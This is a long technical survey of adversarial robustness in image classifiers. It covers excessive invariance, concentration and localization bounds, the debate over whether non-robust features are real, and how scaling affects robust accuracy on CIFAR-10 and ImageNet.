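Making a classifier less sensitive can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain this using the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. A classifier that labels the original image correctly and keeps that answer under every change up to some larger size must misclassify the changed image. If it keeps its answer only under smaller changes, it can still be fooled by larger ones that leave the true label intact.

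They tested this on MNIST digits, partly by editing 50 of them by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of these edited digits, at least 70% of human judges chose the same new label. They then tried the edited digits on a network that had been proven to keep the original label under any change within this limit for at least 87% of test images. The proof was correct, but the network agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits.

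An automated method that blended digits with similar ones from other classes changed the human label less often. On the images where it succeeded with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Training with budgets below 0.1 also made networks more prone to this error than undefended ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same general effect.

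An overly robust network can still score well on ordinary tests because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, with few ambiguous shapes between the classes. This lets a network rely on a pattern that is robust but has little to do with the digit's identity. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict the label "8" in MNIST, and still does so under changes of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting digits during training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

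A better measure of distance could in principle remove the tension, but it would have to place every image closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because with such a measure, one could label any new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

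## Are real images spread out enough for the geometric theorems to apply?

The geometric theorems guarantee nearby errors only if inputs are spread widely through the input space. The other three accounts don't need that assumption. Two easily confused properties of the data matter here. Localization compares the volume of the region a class occupies with the volume of the whole space. Concentration describes how fast the share of actual images inside an error region grows as we widen the region.

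### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for any classifier to resist attack. They place all inputs in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and assume that no data lie close to its edge. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for all but a share δ of inputs, it still gives the original label after any L2 change of at most ε. A class with distribution q is localized at rate ε if, for some constant C, a set S holds nearly all of it in a volume that shrinks exponentially with n:

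q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε).

Their first theorem is that if an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized at rate ε. To prove it, they take the region that the classifier assigns to a class it handles robustly. An image that no attacker can push out of this region must lie at least ε from its boundary. In high dimensions, removing an outer layer of thickness ε leaves almost none of the region, at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. With n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion. If the class were spread evenly over the region, nearly all its images would be in the outer layer, where an attacker could push them out.

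Localization alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The second theorem therefore requires separation too. Each class k needs a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of it, and at most a small share τ of the class may lie near the other classes' sets:

q_k( ⋃ S_j^{+2ε} over all j ≠ k ) ≤ τ,

where S_j^{+2ε} contains every point within 2ε of S_j. A classifier that fails under attack on at most δ + τ of inputs then exists. It assigns to class k all the points that are within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set. The proof uses only the separation, and the first theorem then implies that at least one class is localized.

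In an example from Pal and colleagues, one class sits in a cap of radius 0.1 on a sphere, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class's density grows without limit toward the centre of the cap, so the bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved gives no information. Yet a flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates the classes, and an attacker making changes of up to 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class, and hardly any of the second, across it.

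They expect photographs to satisfy the separation condition, since a small change to a picture of a dog doesn't produce a picture of a cat. This argument is plausible, but it relies on human vision and doesn't show that training could find the sets. Their check on CIFAR-10 treats the test images as the whole distribution. Any finite list of distinct images has zero volume and some gap between classes, so the check can't establish either condition for photographs in general.

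One classifier with provable robustness works for the special case of data lying near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. It reconstructs an input from a small number of training images and takes the majority label among them. On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, its accuracy was about 97%, and its answer was guaranteed not to change under some changes to the input as large as 0.4. At that size, the accuracy of randomized smoothing, a common certified method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, fell below chance. However, the comparison is biased towards the new classifier, because the attacks had to stay inside the regions where its answer provably can't change.

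### How fast error regions grow in image datasets

Researchers had tried to measure concentration on image datasets some years before. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the smallest share of images that an error region can cover after widening by ε, if it holds at least a share α to begin with. In the notation used earlier, this is

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }.

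They looked for an error region that contains at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images but has few other images close to it. To construct one, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched for half-spaces instead. The table gives the share of held-out CIFAR-10 images in the best region that each method found, before and after widening.

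| L-infinity budget | Outside the boxes, before → after | Half-space, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Each figure is an upper limit on the damage that concentration can force, because some untried region might grow even less. At the usual budget of 8/255, concentration leaves room for a classifier with about 94% robust accuracy, but the best robust network that Mahloujifar and colleagues could cite was wrong on 52.96% of attacked images. That network also had a higher ordinary error rate, 12.7%, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because even a region holding 14.2% of images grew only to 29.2%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative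 Models*, modeled the data with image generators and found a similarly large gap for L2 changes.

A theorem from Prescott and colleagues helps to explain why the regions grow so slowly. For data that follow a Gaussian distribution, a region with probability α grows under L2 to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. A half-space at one end of that direction grows by exactly this amount. Take an error rate of 5% and a change of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, the region must grow to at least 12.6%. If it is 5 in a single direction, 6.1% is possible, however narrow the other directions are.

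In this Gaussian case, concentration depends on the widest direction, not volume. Shrinking a Gaussian cloud equally in all directions makes it more localized, but also moves every point closer to any error region. Evidence of localization can therefore invalidate a bound that assumes a limited peak density, such as the one from Shafahi and colleagues, but it doesn't invalidate the theorems about classifiers that already make errors. For those theorems, the relevant evidence is the slow growth in the table.

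Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that real networks don't make their errors in the regions that grow most slowly. When the data form two Gaussian clusters, the slowest-growing region lies at the far end of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Networks tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous. Using labels from many people, they scored the label uncertainty of each CIFAR-10 test image as 1, minus the share who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. An image officially labeled "cat" that 70% of people call a cat and 20% call a dog scores 0.5.

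Requiring the error region to be about as ambiguous as the errors of leading networks then substantially lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy. But the requirement is based on the errors of existing networks, so the lower limit applies only to classifiers that fail on similarly ambiguous images. A better training method might produce a classifier to which it doesn't apply.

### Localization at higher resolution

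All of these estimates used small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the number of pixels by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several sizes, so the dimension changed while the content stayed the same. They used three datasets: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and 17,411 synthetic pictures that a classifier must trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

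To measure localization, they drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the main directions of variation, and calculated

λ = −ln Vol(box) / n.

If λ is 0, the box is as large as the unit cube of all possible images. In general, e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
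| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The typical side of the box for an average VegSeed class shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Most of this shrinkage also appears when all the classes share one box, so it comes mainly from how little of the space such pictures occupy rather than from how far apart the classes are.

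These numbers make the cube bound useless. A class that fits inside the box must have a peak density of at least e^(nλ). If γ is the mean squared change per pixel value, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images is then at most

1 − exp(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

At 96 by 96 pixels, n is 27,648. With λ = 2.91 and γ = 0.0001, which changes a typical pixel value by about 2.5 brightness steps, the exponent is about +80,000. The bound guarantees nothing unless the exponent is negative or barely above zero. That would require a γ of about 0.93, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.96 on a scale where a change of 1 turns black into white.

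The small number of original images weakens this measurement. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless it encloses more than 27,648 images, and the original classes had only hundreds or a few thousand. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues so flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered the originals to produce at least 30,000 versions per class. With so few images per dimension, the narrowest directions still look narrower than they are. For 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this error would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96, so it could account for roughly a sixth of the rise on VegSeed. The error could be larger here because altered copies of the same few hundred photographs aren't independent.

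The box also includes a lot of empty space between the images, which makes λ too low. But it is too tight as well, because the definition of localization requires a region that holds most of the class, including photographs that nobody has taken yet. Even if the directions of the box had been fixed in advance, a new image would on average fall outside it in nearly two of the 27,648 directions.

None of this makes the bound informative. Making every side of the box ten times as long would lower λ only from 2.91 to 0.61, and the exponent would still be about +17,000. The rate at which localization increases with resolution is much less certain. The boxes also don't measure separation between classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. We therefore know only that these classes probably meet the necessary condition for robustness.

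### Networks still become easier to fool

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, the opposite of what we would expect if localization made robust classifiers easier to learn. They trained four network designs at four resolutions, each with no defence, with adversarial training, or with one of two filters that clean the input, for a total of 192 networks across the three datasets. They attacked each network and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, in units of 0.00001.

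| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Food-30 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

On VegSeed, the typical change to a pixel value fell from 6.6 brightness steps to 1.7. The decline was steepest on ResynthDB, perhaps because the traces an image generator leaves are weaker cues than the shape of a seed or a dish. These figures are upper limits on the smallest change needed, since any attack can miss smaller changes that would also work.

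"Easier to fool" here means that a smaller change per pixel is enough. The total L2 distance rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. If errors had stayed at a fixed L2 distance, the mean squared change per pixel would have fallen 39-fold, because the number of pixels rose 39-fold. It fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 23, respectively.

Using larger images doesn't have to cause this decline. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average every 4-by-4 block and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as they would to fool the 64-pixel network directly. On VegSeed, that is about nine times what the best 256-pixel network withstood. The classifier would lose some ordinary accuracy, which was typically lower at low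 resolution. The networks trained on large images are therefore more fragile than they have to be, probably in part because they use fine detail that the smaller images lack.

### Separating dimension from architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the decline comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because raising the resolution adds dimensions, adds detail to the pictures and gives a convolutional network more positions to sum over. In the theorems for random convolutional networks, the decision boundary is also at a roughly constant L2 distance from the input, so architecture alone could produce much the same trend as geometry.

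One of the four designs offers a partial test because it uses CLIP's image encoder, which always receives pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed to fool this design still fell about 10-fold on VegSeed, 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB as image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Added detail could explain the drop, but a growing input layer can't.

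A cleaner experiment would add dimensions without adding detail, by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Shafahi and colleagues did this with MNIST, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the digits too simple for the result to be conclusive. Researchers could repeat the experiment with more complex images and train several network designs on the enlarged copies, including one that averages each block back into one pixel before classifying. If the designs that work directly on the enlarged images became more fragile while the averaging one did not, the cause would lie in how networks handle extra inputs. If fragility rose only when the images gained real detail, the patterns in that detail would be the more likely cause.

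## Do adversarial perturbations carry real information about the class?

If the fine detail that an attack alters predicts the label, a fragile classifier has learned something true about photographs, and fixing its defects won't be enough to make it robust. Otherwise, the classifier has a defect that better training could remove.

Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained on perturbed images that seemed mislabelled could still classify ordinary photographs. This is the main evidence that adversarial perturbations carry real information about the class. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with the team's replies.

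### Visible features in the altered images

A network trained on the random-label images might learn partly from visible features that the attack pushed slightly toward the assigned label, such as a faint blue tint on a dog picture relabelled "airplane".

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features that provably stay useful under any L2 change of up to 0.25. A linear classifier trained only on these features of the random-label images correctly classified 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.3% for the full network of Ilyas and colleagues. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. More complex visible features could leak too, so the random-label result overstates the evidence for fragile patterns.

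The same test gave 6.8% accuracy on the shifted-label images, which is worse than guessing. This simple kind of leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7% that a full network reached on that set.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing about the true classes

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without adding anything that helps a new network recognise the target class. An ordinary attack lowers the loss L(f, x, t), where f is the attacked network, x the image and t the target class. Nakkiran's attack lowers

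L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten more networks of the same design, trained from different random weights. The search has to fool f while the other ten keep giving the right answer. A pattern that all the networks associate with the target class would raise the second term, so the search avoids it.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, scored against the true labels and against the shifted ones.

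| Attack and budget | Fools the attacked network | Fools a freshly trained network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

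Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible content with its wrong labels. This rules out the claim that every adversarial example relies on a pattern that predicts the target class. The changes could still carry some signal, because the second term also rewards changes that raise the ten networks' confidence in the original class. A perturbation on a dog picture might therefore contain real evidence for "dog".

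Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples and replied that both kinds exist, so a network would still rely on fragile patterns if its quirks were removed.

They also argued that networks can rely more on the fragile patterns than on visible content, and their own network did, with 43.7% for the fragile patterns and 16.2% for visible content. Nakkiran used an ordinary L-infinity attack and found the reverse, with 23.7% for the fragile patterns and 40.4% for visible content. Some signal for the true classes remains, but how much a network relies on it depends on the attack.

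The signal is strong enough to be a security problem. Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker who could change every training image by an L2 distance of 0.5, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the trained network give labels shifted by one class on 43.7% of test images.

Nakkiran also built a task in which fragility is purely a defect. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit a wrong label, the network has to separate one black image from nearly identical ones by its noise, which makes the network's output change steeply. A network trained for only one pass through the data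 was robust.

### Information about photographs or about the attacked network

In another of the Distill comments, Eric Wallace suggested that perturbations might teach a new network simply by revealing how the attacked network works. He compared the experiment to distillation, in which one model learns to copy another from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own hypothesis, because a copy can do well on new photographs only if the features it copies are good for classifying them.

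Later theory explains how the copying could work. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on images nearly at right angles to one another. The decision boundary of such a network is flat, so an attack on it moves every image along a single direction u, proportional to

Σ λₖyₖxₖ.

Here the xₖ are the training images, the yₖ are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λₖ are positive weights. If the classes are cats and dogs, the perturbation looks like noise but is a weighted sum of all the cat images minus a weighted sum of all the dog images.

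A linear classifier shows why a new model can learn from this. Suppose we give each of N images a random new label y′ₙ, move it a distance ε along u in the direction of that label, and use the average of label times image as the new classifier's weights. The weights are then

(1/N) Σ y′ₙxₙ + εu.

The original images mostly cancel because their new labels are random, but every perturbation adds the same εu. With 50,000 random images of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, what remains of the images typically shifts a new image's score by about 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the perturbations shift the score by more than that for any image whose component along u is greater than 0.5 in magnitude.

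Kumano and colleagues proved a similar result for their networks, but only for perturbations of order √(d/N) or less, where d is the number of input values. These are far smaller than the perturbations used in practice. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes this limit and allows any data distribution, but assumes a very wide network whose hidden units barely change during training. The required width grows at least as fast as d², which for CIFAR-10 means at least about nine million units, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's tests on simple artificial data, however, about 100 units were enough.

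In the wide network, a perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder that comes from the network's random starting weights. It therefore contains information from the data, but also an artefact of that particular network. The remainder shrinks relative to the sum as the input dimension and training time grow.

These theorems show that the new network copies the old one, but they don't show that the old one learned anything true. In an experiment for the first paper, Kumano and colleagues used random images with random labels, so there was no real pattern to find. The original network memorised the labels. A new network, trained only on fresh noise with perturbations added, then gave the memorised label for up to 99% of the original images. Perturbations can carry memorised random labels as easily as real patterns, so the evidence for a real signal has to come from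 accuracy on photographs that neither network has seen.

Shamir and colleagues explain even that accuracy without appealing to fragile patterns in photographs. In their two-class example, an attack pushes pictures of cats down from the sheet of natural images and pictures of guacamole up. A network trained on the displaced images, with the labels swapped, learns a boundary that runs just above the displaced cats and just below the displaced guacamole. An unaltered cat therefore lies above the boundary, on the "cat" side. On this explanation, the new network still uses visible content to tell where the boundary dips and where it rises.

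Putting the perturbations on pure noise removes that visible content. Kumano and colleagues trained networks on images altered by L2 attacks, and the table shows the networks' accuracy on real test images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. Guessing gets 10% on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Altered real images, random labels | Altered real images, shifted labels | Altered noise |
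|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

Networks trained on perturbations alone learned something about real images on the two simpler datasets, but nothing on CIFAR-10. The dimpled-manifold explanation from Shamir and colleagues does not predict the success on the simpler datasets. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the networks failed on CIFAR-10 because noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to apply what it learns from one to the other. Until someone tests that, the dimpled-manifold explanation remains possible for CIFAR-10, the dataset at the centre of the debate.

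### Other training objectives

A pattern can predict a label and still be trivial. For instance, if someone stamps the same mark on every training picture of a cat, a network will learn the mark. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore call a feature truly useful only if networks can learn from it under several training objectives.

They rebuilt training images much as Ilyas and colleagues had, using either an ordinary or an adversarially trained network as the filter. They then trained networks on these images to predict the label or to do one of three tasks that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal outputs and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. They divided this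 by the accuracy obtained after the same training on the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four objectives was 0.791 for images with robust features and 0.307 for images with non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest fractions were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust features, although non-robust features reached 0.645 when the network learned from labels. Attacks transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the networks had the same design.

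These results show that fragile patterns are not equally useful to every kind of learner, but they don't show that the patterns are "not real". An objective that never uses labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting the label. The results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that a network's objective helps determine which patterns it learns.

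Li and colleagues also retested the images meant to contain only robust features. After ordinary training on labels, robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 18.9% under AutoAttack, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. After training to match altered copies of the same image, robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 was only 0.23%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports robust accuracy at 8/255 of 2.0% after ordinary training on such images and 61.6% after adversarial training. It attributes the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images, so the filter doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly.

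### Signal that holds only within a dataset

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on the altered images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Some of this accuracy could come from visible features, since Goh's objection applies to any version of the experiment with random labels.

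When the test images had added noise, blur or changes in contrast, these networks did only slightly better than guessing on every set except the pneumonia one. On retinal scans, the same corruptions reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks from 82.9% to 27.7%, while adversarially trained networks fell only from 72.6% to 60.9%. A fragile pattern can therefore predict the label well within one dataset and fail after modest changes to the images. The corruptions were artificial, so we don't know how well the patterns would predict labels for images from another hospital.

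### How much of a perturbation is signal

An adversarial perturbation can lower a classifier's score by changing both real patterns and quirks. Suppose a network's "dog" score is 10, and depends on a genuine fur texture with weight 4 and on a memorised quirk with weight 3, in perpendicular directions. The smallest change that brings the score to zero has length 2, with 1.6 along the texture and 1.2 along the quirk. The change in texture causes 64% of the drop in score, and the change in the quirk causes the other 36%. If training removed the quirk and left the score at 10, the smallest successful change would increase only from 2 to 2.5.

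*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this mixture in real networks. It passes each altered image to four more networks of the same design and scores how far their average output moves. A score near 0 indicates a quirk of the attacked network, while a score of 1 means the average output moved as much as it usually differs between ordinary images of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks at small perturbation budgets exploited quirks, while attacks at larger budgets mostly affected the other networks too.

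Quirks are also easy to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label, compared with only 3.9% of examples made with Nakkiran's method. The network returned to the original label on 85.7% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method.

This measure's weakness is that it treats any effect on other networks as a sign of real patterns. The paper supports that reading by showing that networks don't learn anything useful from attacks that don't transfer. But networks of the same design can share weaknesses for other reasons, such as storing overlapping features in the same arrangement.

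A better experiment would separate real patterns from both shared weaknesses and private quirks. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Split a collection of photographs in half and train several network designs on each half.
2. Attack a network from one half, and divide each perturbation into the part that lies along the gradients of networks from the other half and the part that doesn't.
3. Add each part separately, at the same length, to images with shifted labels, and train new networks on them.
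4. Test the new networks on photographs that no earlier network has seen.
5. Repeat everything with random labels on the original photographs, so that the two halves have no true pattern in common.

The division in step 2 would show how much of the drop in the attacked network's score comes from the shared part. Step 4 would test whether that part predicts real classes, and step 5 would measure how much of it appears even when there is nothing true to learn. Training sets that mix ordinary attacks with Nakkiran's in known proportions would help calibrate the accuracies in step 4. Running the experiment at several budgets would also show whether the nearest errors are mostly quirks. If they are, better training could move them farther away even if the real patterns remained.

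## Can training, scale or closeness to human perception remove the weakness?

The four accounts imply different prospects for making classifiers robust. If geometry sets the limit, robust accuracy can rise only as a classifier's errors become very rare. If the cause is fragile but useful patterns, a network can become robust by no longer using them, but its ordinary accuracy should then fall somewhat, however much data it has. If the cause is network design and training, a better method should make networks robust without that loss. If networks' categories are too large, robust networks should have smaller categories, and perhaps judgements closer to people's.

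### The record on CIFAR-10

On RobustBench, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 87.14% ordinary accuracy. The top entry in 2026 has 73.71% robust and 93.68% ordinary accuracy, and comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the leaderboard still had no model newer than 2024.

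The leaderboard results count against the strictest geometric prediction, because they show that a network's ordinary error rate doesn't determine how fragile it is. The undefended network gets 5.22% of ordinary test images wrong and has no robust accuracy. The top network gets slightly more wrong, 6.32%, yet withstands the attack on 73.71% of the images. These results don't refute the theorems, which only limit how far away the nearest error can be, and 73.71% is still well below the roughly 94% that measured concentration on CIFAR-10 allows.

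Most of the rise came from more training images and larger networks. The table covers one design, WideResNet-70-16, which has about 267 million parameters.

| Year | Images added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra images from outside the dataset | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
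| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training methods also changed between these entries, but the two from 2020 come from the same study, where the extra images added almost nine points. Image quality matters as well as quantity, since 50 million good images helped more than 100 million worse ones. Larger networks also did better. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a small network reached 58.50%, a medium one 63.38% and the large one 66.10%.

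*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that training on as little as 1% of the extra synthetic images, chosen for their similarity to the test images, could make a network about as robust as training on all of them. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to the test set, and it might be smaller on new photographs.

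Some of the reported progress has also disappeared under stronger attacks. MeanSparse, which modifies a network that is already robust, raised the top network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack lowered it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's AutoAttack score. Another network's score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack.

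### Larger networks on ImageNet

MeanSparse also ranks first among the ImageNet networks that Bunzel took from the leaderboard, with 78.80% ordinary accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack and may be a little too high, given what happened on CIFAR-10.

The best published results are higher and aren't on that list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% ordinary accuracy at the same budget, while the best earlier network they compared it with reached 59.6% and 78.9%. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. Training still took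 about 12 times as much computation as it had for the earlier network.

Wang and colleagues' smaller runs show that the benefits of more data and a larger model depend on each other. On the standard ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, moving from the second-largest model in these runs to the largest raised robust accuracy only from 54.7% to 54.9%. With a training set ten times as large, and longer training, the same move raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. Changing only the dataset, with the number of training samples held fixed, added 1.4 points. These three comparisons use a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation at their largest scale.

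The billion-parameter network also resisted kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Its robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2 was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. So it hadn't just learned to resist changes measured by one distance, which is the worry that excessive invariance raises.

Progress since then has been slow. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with synthetic images and larger models. If they used the standard perturbation budget, that is half a percentage point above the 2024 result.

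### What robustness costs

Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design, or the closest design with a published result. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Hardly any beat their ordinary counterpart, and none by more than half a point.

The persistent loss of ordinary accuracy in robust networks fits the features account. But ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together over time, which doesn't match the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, where robustness can be gained only by losing accuracy and more data doesn't help. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had a mean ordinary accuracy of 62.56%, some 25 points below the best ordinary network at the time. By 2024 the mean was 77.35%, and the gap had shrunk to less than 14 points. The early networks were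 evidently far from any limit set by the data.

It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable. Many robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, while most of their ordinary counterparts were not, so the matched comparison may understate the gap. About half of the 184 matches also pair networks with related designs rather than the same design.

### A projected ceiling

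Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more of the same could go. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, the main one is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack (mixed with some ordinary loss), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is what would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Poorer images raise both E and the second term.

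The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Training with more computation gave the record of 73.71%.

The paper also forecast that scaling could raise robust accuracy on this benchmark only to about 90%, the level that corresponds to the remaining loss E. Reaching human performance, which the paper also estimates at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end processors. The paper's best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the curve to nearly a billion times as much computation.

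I wouldn't lean heavily on a curve stretched that far.

The forecast covers one dataset, one family of networks and one training recipe, so it is weak evidence about what a different method could do. But the computation needed is so large that, for this recipe, scale alone probably won't be enough.

### When the attack changes what people see

Part of the ceiling may come from the test. The attack on the record network succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these altered images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The people were on average about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions, and each lost at least 21 points.

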